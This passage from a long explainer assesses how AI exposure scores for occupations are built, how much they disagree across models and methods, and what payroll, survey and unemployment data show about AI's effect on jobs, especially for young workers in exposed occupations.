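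The rankings also change quickly. Between December 2024 and February 2026, 42 percent of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking based on Claude conversations. Yin and Ogut attribute this mainly to changes in who used Claude, for instance after the launch of its coding tool, though better models could explain some of it.

Matching conversations to occupations also causes errors. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations are matched to the O\*NET task "Edit written materials or documents," but only 1.6 percent of workers are in occupations that include that task. Many of these conversations presumably come from people in unrelated jobs who want help with an email.

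The method of calculation can matter as much as the data. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) calculated one set of scores from Claude data on individual tasks and another from ChatGPT data on 41 broad work activities. The Claude scores ranged from 5 to 62 percent and averaged 14.5 percent, while the ChatGPT scores ranged from 27 to 40 percent and averaged 32.7 percent. A score of 27 percent is therefore well above the Claude average but is the lowest of the ChatGPT scores.

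### When different models apply the same rules

The 2023 scores were not very stable. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on about two-thirds of the labels. When Eloundou and colleagues reworded GPT-4's instructions, 76 percent of its new labels matched the old ones.

In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (2026), Yin, Vu and Persico gave the same tasks and rules to three newer models. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement was as low as 57 percent. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, one model rated 14 percent of the average job's tasks as exposed, while another rated 51 percent as exposed. Yin's article in IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), gives the same two numbers as shares of occupations with high exposure, so anyone quoting them should check which definition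 applies.

The ratings differ even more for particular jobs. GPT-4 rated economists 10 percent exposed, GPT-5 just over 50 percent and Claude 80 percent, according to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*. Claude also gave high ratings to managers, from chief executives to factory floor supervisors, while Google's Gemini rated them very low. The gap may reflect different assumptions about what it would mean for AI to supervise people.

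Newer models might give higher ratings because AI can do more than it could in 2023. But that cannot explain the gap between Gemini and Claude, both newer models that rated the same tasks. GPT-4, the oldest model, gave the ratings closest to measured AI use. This may be because use lags behind what AI can do, in which case the higher ratings could be more accurate in a few years.

A study's conclusion can depend on which model scores exposure. In one of Yin and colleagues' comparisons of counties, higher exposure was associated with a statistically significant fall in employment when they used one model's scores, and with an insignificant rise when they used another's.

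There is also evidence that different models can give similar scores. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), a study of which tasks AI could learn through trial and error with feedback, used three models released after those in Yin and colleagues' study. The models' average scores for nearly 18,000 tasks were 29, 30 and 34 out of 100. The paper's rules differed from Eloundou and colleagues', and part of the closer agreement may come from a separate step that screens out physical tasks.

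Across all tasks, the new scores had a correlation of about 0.92 with the 2023 scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. Among tasks that passed the screen, the correlation was only about 0.4. So the two sets of scores mostly agree about which work is physical, but much less about which office work AI can do. This is a weakness because most of the jobs people worry about are office jobs.

Asking AI to judge its own work does not solve the problem. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared AI judges' ratings of AI-written responses with workers' ratings in 307 occupations. Most workers found the responses acceptable in 69 percent of the occupations, so calling them acceptable in every occupation would have been wrong in 31.3 percent. The best AI judge did barely better, disagreeing with the workers' majority in 30.9 percent.

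### Measurement choices that no data can settle

In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) studied how such choices affect the number of workers counted as exposed. They had seven openly available models rate every O\*NET task, using rules updated for the AI systems of 2026. The models also received relevant news and research, facts about the workplace, and instructions to break each task into parts and label it according to the part that takes the most time.

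Their final scores differ greatly from the 2023 ones for some occupations.

| Occupation | 2023 score | 2026 score |
|---|---|---|
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| General pediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |

Three of the four occupations had almost the same score in 2023, but in 2026 two of them were near the top and one was near zero. Scores fell most for jobs that require physical work or live interaction, such as examining a child or recording a hearing. The new scores also have errors. Nearly a quarter of the tasks that people used Claude for got an E0 label, often because AI could help with the paperwork but not with the main part of the task.

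The most important choice was how much credit to give E2 tasks, for which AI would need additional software. The table shows how many millions of American workers are in occupations that score above 0.5. The adjusted version gives more weight to the models whose ratings best match Claude usage.

| Credit for E2 tasks | 2023 scores | 2026 scores | 2026 scores, adjusted to Claude usage |
|---|---|---|---|
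| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 (usual choice) | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With the 2023 scores, the number of exposed workers rises from 5.5 million to 74.1 million as the analyst gives more credit to software that nobody has built, without any change in what AI can do. Someone looking for job losses this year should give such software little credit, while someone planning a ten-year training program should give it more. Whether exposure looks higher or lower than in 2023 also depends on this choice.

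The instructions also had a large effect. When they left out the additional information and the step of breaking tasks down, the same seven models put 69.0 million workers above 0.5, instead of 39.0 million.

Adjusting the scores to match Claude usage moved exposure toward better-paid workers. In the lowest-paid fifth of the workforce, the share with scores above 0.5 fell from 4.7 percent with the 2023 scores to 0.5 percent with the adjusted ones. In the highest-paid fifth, it rose from 34.2 to 38.4 percent. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the unadjusted scores for describing what AI can do, because the adjusted ones partly reflect who uses Claude.

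They also tested how well scores identify the tasks that people use Claude for. Given one task with recorded use and one without, the 2023 scores ranked the used task higher about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Among tasks rated E1 or E2, this fell to 54 percent. The new scores reached 64 to 67 percent, which is better but still leaves a lot of room for error when comparing office jobs with each other.

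### Combining several scores

Frank and colleagues (2025), whose study Lund and colleagues review, compared a decade of exposure scores and found that they were weakly related and sometimes pointed in opposite directions. No single score predicted well which occupations had a high risk of unemployment. A weighted combination of five scores did better, explaining 29.8 percent of the variation in risk. Adding the combination to data on education, skills and region raised the explained share by 18 percentage points, to 75.5 percent.

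This is a good argument against relying on one score, but weaker evidence that the combination measures the effects of AI. A combination weighted toward the most informative scores will usually fit the same data better than any one of them. Several of the scores also predate modern language models. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a research brief on these indicators, explains that older measures mostly rated repetitive, lower-paid work as exposed, whereas recent ones give that rating to analytical, administrative and managerial work. The combination may have predicted unemployment partly because workers in routine jobs have long been more likely to become unemployed.

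The economist Jacob Schaal is more optimistic about using AI to rate tasks. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) rates tasks by features that should make them easier or harder to automate, such as how much data exists and how much unwritten know-how the task takes. Despite the different approach, the results had a correlation of 0.72 with the 2023 scores. But as in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, some of that agreement probably comes from the easy distinction between office and physical work.

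### Why a high score does not mean job loss

Eloundou and colleagues do not distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them, so an occupation's exposure score is the same whether AI reduces, preserves or increases the hours of work needed. Suppose AI halves the time that a translation agency's staff spend on half of their work, so that each order takes 25 percent less time. If customers order as much as before, the agency needs 25 percent fewer hours of work. If lower prices bring in a third more orders, it needs the same number of hours (4/3 × 0.75 = 1), and if orders rise by half, it needs 12.5 percent more.

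Scores also leave out the cost of using AI and the obstacles to adopting it. Eloundou and colleagues rate authorizing drug refills at a pharmacy as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory found no sign of people using Claude for it. Legal limits, incompatible software and the need for a person to check the results can delay adoption for years.

Task lists also leave out part of what a job involves. An office manager may know which supplier to call in an emergency or when to keep two colleagues apart, and O\*NET has no entry for either. Eloundou and colleagues accept that if task lists do not describe work properly, their analysis "would largely be invalidated." Lund and colleagues point out that the models in Yin's study differed most on supervisors and on jobs that mix mental and physical work, where this kind of knowledge matters a lot.

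Employment may also depend on how the exposed tasks are spread across a job. Massenkoff and McCrory cite research suggesting that in some jobs employment might fall only once AI can do part of every task. If AI does nine of a technician's ten tasks but someone still has to visit the customer, the employer may need almost as many technicians as before.

An earlier attempt to predict job losses from the nature of the work is a reason for caution about exposure scores. A prominent study classified about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to offshoring. Massenkoff and McCrory note that a decade later, employment in most of those jobs had kept growing at a healthy rate.

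AI could also hurt workers in occupations with low scores. Cooks and cashiers could face more competition if displaced office workers applied for the same jobs, much as displaced factory workers competed for jobs in shops and services.

Usage measures can mask job losses. A translator who asks Claude for help every day adds to the recorded use of AI in translation. If her agency replaces her with a specialized system from another company, her use disappears from Anthropic's data and translation looks less exposed. Yin and Ogut conclude that usage data are better at showing where AI helps its users than where it replaces workers.

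### What the scores are good for

Researchers can use exposure scores to sort workers into groups and compare what happens to them. If employment, hours or pay fall in high-scoring occupations but not in low-scoring ones, AI becomes a more likely cause. The scores cannot show how many jobs will disappear, and researchers still have to rule out other differences between the groups as the cause, such as how much employers overhired during the pandemic.

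Researchers can compare exposure scores with recorded AI use, but they do not yet have evidence to check what the scores predict about jobs. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* goes a little too far in arguing that there is no evidence to compare the predictions with, so nobody can yet know whether the scores are correct.

Errors in an exposure score can hide an effect of AI. Suppose AI reduces employment by 4 percent in occupations that are truly exposed and has no effect elsewhere. If the score sorts every worker correctly, the gap between the exposed and unexposed groups is 4 percentage points. If 30 percent of the workers in each group belong in the other, employment falls by 2.8 percent in the group scored as exposed and by 1.2 percent in the group scored as unexposed. The gap shrinks to 1.6 points, which a small survey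 could easily miss.

Errors that follow a pattern can reverse the gap as well as shrink it. When Yin and Ogut used data on consumers' conversations with Claude, higher exposure was associated with lower employment. When they used data from businesses instead, the estimate became positive, though not statistically significant.

Some rules would make the scores safer to use:

- Use several scores, including at least one of what AI could do and one of what people use it for. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) averages the ratings of eight models because they disagree about the overall level of exposure. It is worth publishing the separate results as well, since an average can hide the disagreement.
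- Give the date of the scores and the AI system they describe. Eloundou and colleagues' raters had in mind a model that could read only 2,000 words at a time and knew nothing about recent events.
- Decide which occupations belong in each group before looking at what happened to their workers. Otherwise it is too easy to pick the score that gives the most striking result.
- Rescore the tasks regularly, but keep the old versions. If a new model gives higher scores than an old one, AI may have improved or the new model may simply be more generous. Having the new model rate what the old AI system could do would help to tell these apart.
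- Report how the results change with other credits for E2 tasks, other cutoffs and other sources of usage data. For usage measures, include a version weighted by employment.
- Base the score on evidence that others can check. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, argue against relying only on what a model already believes about a task.
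- Compare ranks or broad groups instead of raw scores, because 30 percent can mean quite different things on two scales.
- Never treat a score as a verdict on an individual worker or as the only basis for distributing money. In Yin and Ogut's example of a $10 billion retraining fund, a ranking based on chatbot use would send $3.9 billion to occupations that the ranking based on employment does not identify as exposed.

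When the scores disagree, a sensible first step is to compare the occupations they agree are more exposed with those they agree are less exposed. Customer service representatives rank near the top of both Anthropic's list and Yin and Ogut's reweighted one, and few measures would rank dishwashers nearly as high. Uncertain cases, such as economists and chief executives, could form a separate group. Leaving them out would be a mistake, because AI may affect them too.

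## Tracing changes in employment to AI

To find out whether AI has changed employment, researchers combine exposure scores with a date. They compare more exposed occupations with less exposed ones, before and after AI tools became widely available. Most choose November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The estimate is the difference between two changes:

estimated effect = change in more exposed occupations − change in less exposed occupations

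If employment falls by 3 percent among paralegals and similar workers while it grows by 2 percent among electricians and similar workers, the estimated effect of AI is −5 percentage points. A recession that hit both groups equally would not change the estimate. The method assumes that employment in the two groups would have changed by the same percentage without AI. Researchers cannot observe that, but they can check whether employment in the two groups moved together before the chosen date.

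### How an earlier trend creates a false effect

The invented figures below show employment as an index, set to 100 in November 2022.

| | November 2020 | November 2022 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less exposed occupations | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Exposed occupations that were already shrinking | 104 | 100 | 96 |
| Exposed occupations that stop growing | 94 | 100 | 100 |

For the shrinking occupations, the comparison after November 2022 gives an effect of −4. The same calculation for the two years before ChatGPT also gives −4. Since the estimate did not change when ChatGPT arrived, it is not evidence that AI reduced employment in these occupations.

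The opposite error occurs with occupations that stop growing. The comparison gives zero for them, even though they had been gaining 6 points every two years. If AI ended that growth, the comparison would hide AI's effect.

Subtracting the earlier trend gives 0 in one case and −6 in the other, but these figures are right only if the trend would have continued. Office jobs did unusually well in 2020 and 2021, when restaurants closed and office staff could work from home. That boom was unlikely to last, so some of the later decline may be a return to normal.

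The date itself is also doubtful. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 raised public awareness of AI more than it improved what AI could do. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, point out that AI models were improving steadily before then and that employers may hire based on what they expect AI to do later.

### Payroll records of young workers

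The best-known evidence that AI has affected employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for employers of more than 26 million Americans. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. The paper sorts occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, using scores from Eloundou and colleagues.

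| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ages 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths of occupations | −11% |
| Ages 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | +4% |
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than it would be had it kept pace with their employment in other occupations (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Workers over 25 show no comparable gap.

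About half of the 19 percent shortfall comes from growth in less exposed occupations, and some of that growth may be people who would otherwise have had exposed jobs. The shortfall therefore does not mean that one in five young workers lost a job. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations would each have employed 100 people, but five people who would have become programmers become baristas instead. Exposed employment is then 95 and other employment is 105, so the shortfall is 9.5 percent, although only five people took different jobs and all of them are working.

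The decline in employment came from reduced hiring. Young workers in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave their employers, and their departure rate fell at least as much as that of young workers in the least exposed occupations. A wave of layoffs would have led to more departures. Base pay hardly diverged between the two groups, but the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

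The most suggestive result is that young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations where people more often hand tasks over to AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with Claude's help. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common. The difference was about 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 40. Use that mainly helps people had no such association. It is hard to see why higher interest rates would produce this pattern. However, the classification covers Claude's users, who differ from the workforce as a whole.

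It is much less certain how far the result applies to the whole country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their ADP records with the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau. In the ADP records, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13.2 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the national survey, the relative fall was 2.2 points, with an uncertainty range from a 5.5-point fall to a 1.1-point rise.

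The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, where the gaps were 23.1 and 21.3 points. They disagree in education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs for young people fell behind by 7.4 points in the ADP records but pulled ahead by 24.5 points in the national survey. Part of the difference may come from new population estimates, which make the survey's totals for 2022 and 2024 hard to compare. A decline in white-collar industries looks real, but it would be a mistake to apply the 19 percent figure to every young American in an exposed occupation. The 8 percent decline that Dominski and colleagues found among workers under 30 in the household survey also suggests a smaller national effect.

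### Unemployment by exposure

Studies of unemployment have mostly been more reassuring. In *AI and Jobs*, Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) used the household survey to compare unemployment among people in occupations more and less exposed to AI, using five measures of exposure. According to Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again*, they found no detectable difference with three of the measures, including the one they preferred, and a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points with the other two.

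SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, extended this work to 2026. It found that since 2022 the unemployment rate had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. Massenkoff and McCrory also found no clear rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but they found suggestive evidence that employers had slowed hiring of younger people in exposed occupations.

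*Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) used the same survey and got a different answer. Between late 2022 and May 2026, unemployment rose by 1.4 percentage points in the most exposed group and 0.4 in the two least exposed groups. The rise came mainly from a lower chance of finding a job.

The results disagree partly because their top group is narrower. It contains only occupations with scores of at least 0.75, such as programmers, bookkeepers and data entry keyers, and makes up 4 percent of the labor force. If the effect is confined to such jobs, comparing whole fifths dilutes it. They also use Eloundou and colleagues' scores, while the SIEPR figures use an older measure.

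The results also depend on how unemployed people with no previous occupation are treated. Ahn and Carollo leave them out of their main figures. When they assign these people the average exposure scores of similar people with very little work experience, the rise in the least exposed group grows from 0.4 to 0.9 points. This is still smaller than the rise in the most exposed group, but much of the difference between the two groups disappears.

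### Why the two kinds of study can both be right

The household survey assigns unemployed people to the last job they had, not the one they want. An occupation might have 1,000 workers and 40 unemployed people whose last job was in it. Each year 100 workers retire or move on and employers hire 100 graduates. Then employers use AI to do some of the work and hire only 50.

Employment in the occupation falls by 5 percent, from 1,000 to 950, but the occupation's unemployment rate barely moves, from 3.8 percent (40 ÷ 1,040) to 4.0 percent (40 ÷ 990), because the 50 graduates never worked in it. Some might take jobs in cafés and count as employed café workers. If a café then lets one of them go, the survey records an unemployed café worker. Others might go back to university and leave the labor force. Those who search for a first job count as unemployed, but not in any occupation.

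The national unemployment rate rose by about 0.7 percentage points between November 2022 and May 2026. Unemployed people to whom Ahn and Carollo could not assign a score from any recent job account for about 0.2 points of that rise. A study that ranks unemployed people by their old occupation has to leave them out or guess where they rank.

The flows in the household survey fit this account. *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, a Dallas Fed study by Atkinson and Yamco, found no increase in layoffs among young people in the most exposed occupations. Unemployed people from these occupations also found work about as often as other unemployed people. But fewer young people went straight from outside the labor force into an exposed job. The chance that a young entrant to the labor force found such a job within the first month dropped by more than 3 percentage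 points from its peak in November 2023, while the chance of finding a job with low exposure held steady.

Employment problems among graduates can rise while unemployment in exposed occupations stays flat. Employment counts are the better measure of whether employers are still hiring beginners. They cannot show what happened to the people who were turned away, and they also fall if fewer young people want these jobs.

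### Declines that began before ChatGPT

The strongest challenge to an AI explanation is timing. In the study mentioned at the start, Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that job postings fell more steeply in exposed occupations from early 2022, which they attribute to rising interest rates. Frank and colleagues also report that researchers at the New York Fed, using different exposure scores, found a decline in postings that began before ChatGPT. Postings for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations fell at similar rates, which does not fit the idea that AI replaces beginners first.

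Frank and colleagues first use monthly records of unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025. For each state and each of 22 broad occupational groups, they estimate the chance that a worker is claiming benefits. This chance is usually 20 to 80 percent lower in exposed occupations than in unexposed ones. The gap began to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. But the chance of claiming benefits in exposed occupations rose before ChatGPT's release and then leveled off, whereas a growing effect of AI should have pushed it higher after the release.

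Early 2022 was also an unusually good time to have an office job. The later risk is close to its pre-pandemic level, so much of the rise looks like the end of a boom. In some states, however, including California and Washington, the risk for computer workers rose after ChatGPT's release, so timing alone cannot rule out AI as a cause there.

These records do not contradict the payroll evidence, because benefit claims mostly reflect layoffs and the payroll decline came from reduced hiring. Claims also miss many new graduates, so Frank and colleagues studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles as well. Graduates of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes had at the same stage, and the shortfall began months before ChatGPT's release. These graduates were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs generally, which suggests a broad shortage of good jobs for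 graduates.

Employment data can mislead when they follow some graduating classes for longer than others. When Frank and colleagues compared every class over the same 12 months, the 2023 graduates who got jobs exposed to AI had found work faster than their classmates, which is the usual pattern. Without that limit, the 2023 and 2024 graduates in exposed jobs seemed to have searched longer than their classmates, but the data had followed these two classes for less time than earlier ones.

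ChatGPT cannot have started a decline that began before its release. AI could still have deepened the decline later, and the LinkedIn data end in December 2024, before much of the recent progress in AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have data to June 2026 and tried to measure how much of the gap they found is a return to normal. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. It was back to its starting level by November 2022, and then fell about 17 points further.

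If the end of the pandemic boom fully explained the fall, the fall should have stopped in late 2022. This is a good argument against a temporary correction, but a weaker one against the idea that employers have permanently lost interest in new graduates for some other reason.

Government records provide mixed evidence on whether AI has changed employment. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Tucker (2026) found that hiring of young people in AI-exposed industries fell immediately after ChatGPT's release. However, adjusted data indicate that some of these trends may have begun earlier.

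### Testing the rival explanations

A rival explanation must involve something that hit exposed occupations harder than others when their relative employment fell. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several by controlling for occupations' characteristics. The table shows how far employment at ages 22 to 25 fell in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses.

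| What the comparison adjusts for | Firms tracked since 2018 | Firms tracked since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
| Share of job postings that offer remote work | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| All three | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Adjusting for this makes almost no difference to the results in the table. But for benefit claims, Frank and colleagues find no additional effect in the period after ChatGPT once they allow exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates.

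Neither test is decisive. The payroll study measures sensitivity to interest rates using rate changes before 2020. That measure mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software companies and banks. Frank and colleagues had only a few large rate changes to study, and the largest came in the year ChatGPT was released. Interest rates are a plausible cause of the deterioration in 2022 but a poor explanation for 2026, because the gap among young workers kept widening after rates had stopped rising and begun to fall.

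Technology firms hired heavily in 2020 and 2021 and then cut back. A 2022 tax change also made software development more expensive by requiring companies to spread the deduction for developers' salaries over five years. If either were the main cause of the gap, leaving out technology jobs should shrink it a lot. But leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the estimate, and leaving out technology firms lowers it only slightly. Over-hiring in other industries could still have contributed.

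**Remote work.** New staff may be harder to train when their colleagues work from home, which would discourage firms from hiring them. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that controlling for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and the hiring of juniors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could and still found a link. Lambert and Schindler use online profiles and job postings, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payrolls, and the two teams define a junior differently. The payroll study also finds slower growth in exposed jobs that people cannot easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, so remote work is unlikely to be the full explanation.

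Education is an alternative explanation that the data cannot rule out. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the estimated effect of AI by half or more, and what remains could be due to chance. Employers may want fewer graduates because the pandemic damaged their education, or because there are too many of them. But AI is good at the kind of written, formal knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect from the estimate.

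The most and least exposed occupations overlap very little in their share of graduates. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates, so it is hard to compare exposed and unexposed occupations with similar shares. Occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees do provide some evidence. Among these, young people's employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed ones. A problem that affected only graduates could not explain this difference.

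Brookings lists tariffs and immigration as other ways in which occupations differ, and the payroll study adjusts for neither. Tariffs mainly affect firms that make or import goods, and many of their workers are in occupations with low exposure to AI. Lower immigration reduces the supply of workers mostly in jobs such as construction and cleaning. Both should therefore hold down employment in the less exposed group and narrow the gap between it and the more exposed group, so they are more likely to hide an effect of AI than to create a false one.

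Together, these tests make it likely that AI contributed to the weak hiring of young people in exposed occupations, but they do not establish how much of the gap it caused. Adjusting for education roughly halves the estimate for firms tracked since 2018, and the true share could lie outside the range between the adjusted and unadjusted estimates.

### Comparing people and firms that use AI

A more direct test is to look at people and firms that use AI. The economists Humlum and Vestergaard did this in Denmark by linking surveys of workers to official records of their jobs and pay. According to Frank and colleagues, the second wave of this research found that almost everyone used chatbots in workplaces that supported their use, but found no measurable effect on earnings. Users earned more than nonusers, but they already did before ChatGPT.

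This is good evidence that chatbots have not greatly changed the pay of Danes who have jobs. It is less informative about people whom employers decided not to hire, since they have no workplace where they could use a chatbot and no earnings to measure. Denmark's labor market also differs from America's.

In an American study, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) compared firms that advertise for staff to work on generative AI with firms that do not. From 2023, junior employment fell in the first group relative to the second. Frank and colleagues object that junior employment across all the firms had already begun to fall behind senior employment in mid-2022.

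Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not match the anonymous firms in their data to records of AI use, so they compared states. In states where people use Claude most, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 percent, and the decline was smallest where people use it least. This pattern is consistent with an effect of AI, but heavy users of Claude also tend to live in states with many technology companies.

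Firms choose whether to adopt AI, which makes it difficult to compare those that do with those that don't. A company in trouble may buy AI to save money and cut jobs at the same time, making AI's effect on employment look worse than it is. A growing company may adopt AI while hiring, which makes the effect look better than it is.

### How a concentrated loss disappears in national figures

In July 2026 the economist Jed Kolko told EconoFact (2026) that the effects of AI were clearly visible in figures for investment, trade and share prices, but not in the main national statistics on jobs. One would expect this pattern if AI had caused job losses, but only among a small group of workers.

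The Dallas Fed study allows a simple calculation. The share of workers aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4 percent in November 2022 to 15.5 percent in September 2025. That age group is about 9 percent of the labor force. If everyone behind the decline had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by

0.9 × 0.09 = 0.08 percentage points

That is about 140,000 people, based on the size of the labor force in October 2026. Unemployment among people in their early twenties would have risen by about one percentage point, but the national rate is published to one decimal place and moves by a tenth of a point in an ordinary month. If these young people had stayed in education instead, the national rate would not have risen at all. Atkinson and Yamco add that something else connected with exposure, such as education, could have caused the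 decline.

Averaging across ages also hides losses among young workers in exposed occupations. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data, total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4 percent because gains among older workers outweighed those losses.

The Yale Budget Lab has looked for larger changes by tracking the mix of occupations over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*, the lab's researchers report that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed steady. The mix changed slightly faster than it had after computers and the internet arrived, but the faster change had begun before ChatGPT.

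This is strong evidence against mass displacement by that point, but the method is too coarse to detect what the payroll study found. The researchers who used it say it would miss a small fire on the stove but notice if the house were burning down. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and in 2022 about 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. If 19 percent of those had moved to less exposed jobs, only about 1 percent of all workers would have changed groups (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19 = 0.011).

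### A higher natural rate of unemployment

Small effects on particular groups can still add up. At a 2026 conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research, Ahn and Carollo of the Federal Reserve Board presented an estimate of how much language models have raised the natural rate of unemployment, the rate that would remain if the economy were in neither a boom nor a slump. They put the rise at about 0.2 percentage points by mid-2026.

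Their main method divides workers into four groups by how exposed their occupation is to AI and how often employers in their industry advertise for AI skills. For each group, they estimate the monthly chances of losing a job and of finding one, after removing the effects of the business cycle. The natural rate is the unemployment rate at which as many people lose jobs as find them, so it can rise without any additional layoffs, as in the earlier example of a hiring freeze.

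Most of the estimated change comes from a fall in exposed workers' chance of finding a job. The two high-exposure groups contribute about 0.17 points. Most of the rest comes from workers with low exposure in industries where employers rarely ask for AI skills, and probably has causes other than AI, such as immigration.

As a check, they use a second method based on how unequal job seekers' prospects have become. When some people's chances fall well behind others', more of them get stuck in fields where there is little work. The formula is approximately

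rise in unemployment = U × increase in spread ÷ (α × f × √(2π))

Here U is the starting unemployment rate, f is the average monthly chance of finding a job, and α measures how strongly hiring responds to vacancies. The spread is the standard deviation of people's chances of finding a job, and the paper estimates that AI has added 0.8 percentage points to it since late 2022. With U at 4 percent and both f and α at 0.3, the result is 4 × 0.008 ÷ (0.3 × 0.3 × 2.51) = 0.14 points. If α is 0.5, the result is 0.09 points.

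Both methods estimate a small increase, but they rely on much of the same data, and both attribute a lasting change among exposed workers after 2022 to AI unless their adjustments capture another cause. They could therefore count a lasting fall in demand for graduates as an effect of AI even if it had another cause. The group estimates have wide ranges, and Ahn and Carollo describe the result as a risk of a higher natural rate, with considerable uncertainty. They also see signs that exposed workers' prospects began to recover in 2025 and the first half of 2026.

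A rise of 0.2 percentage points in the natural rate of unemployment would be equivalent to about 340,000 people. A strong economy could easily push actual unemployment down at the same time, and the rise would be hard to see because nobody observes the natural rate directly.

### When employers blame AI

Some companies say AI is the reason for their layoffs. These statements are among the least reliable evidence available, although they seem the most direct. Brookings points out that investors and boards keep asking executives how they will use AI to save money, which gives executives a reason to credit AI with decisions they would have made anyway. Chief executives would also rather announce a move to AI than admit they hired too many people.

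Employers may blame AI for job cuts they would have made anyway, a practice critics call "AI washing." Suppose a software company grew from 1,000 employees in 2019 to 1,600 in 2022 and now cuts 200 jobs, citing AI. It still has 40 percent more staff than in 2019. AI may have made the cuts easier, but the company might have made them without it. Frank and colleagues note that employers cite AI in a growing share of announced job cuts, while most studies of AI use still find little or no effect on earnings, hours or vacancies.

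Companies may also understate AI's role. A company that fears bad publicity or a dispute with a union may describe the same decision as a restructuring. AI may have caused some layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research on unemployment insurance claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in jobs exposed to AI.

The bigger problem with counting announced layoffs is that the counts leave out hiring, where most of the evidence of an effect has appeared. If a bank cuts its yearly intake of trainees from 300 to 100 without dismissing anyone, it has no layoffs to announce, and the 200 people it would otherwise have hired do not know they were affected.

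Employers' statements that AI replaced workers are still worth collecting as leads to check. Such a statement is more believable if the company used AI for the work before it cut the jobs, handles as much work as before with fewer people, and has not moved the jobs to a contractor or another country. Researchers could confirm the fall in staff from payroll records, but they would need data on the firm's output, contractors and use of AI to confirm the rest.

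## Sampling error, delays and gaps in the data

Even a well-chosen indicator can miss a small fall in employment. The household and payroll surveys are samples, so their estimates move a little every month depending on who happens to be in them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calls a change statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in ten.

### How large a change must be

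The table gives the smallest changes that would have been statistically significant in October 2026. The household figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Statistical summary table*, and the payroll figure comes from that month's jobs report.

| Indicator | Over one month | Over three months | Over nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs (payroll survey) | 122,000 | – | – |
| Employed people (household survey) | 683,000 | 905,000 | 1,040,000 |
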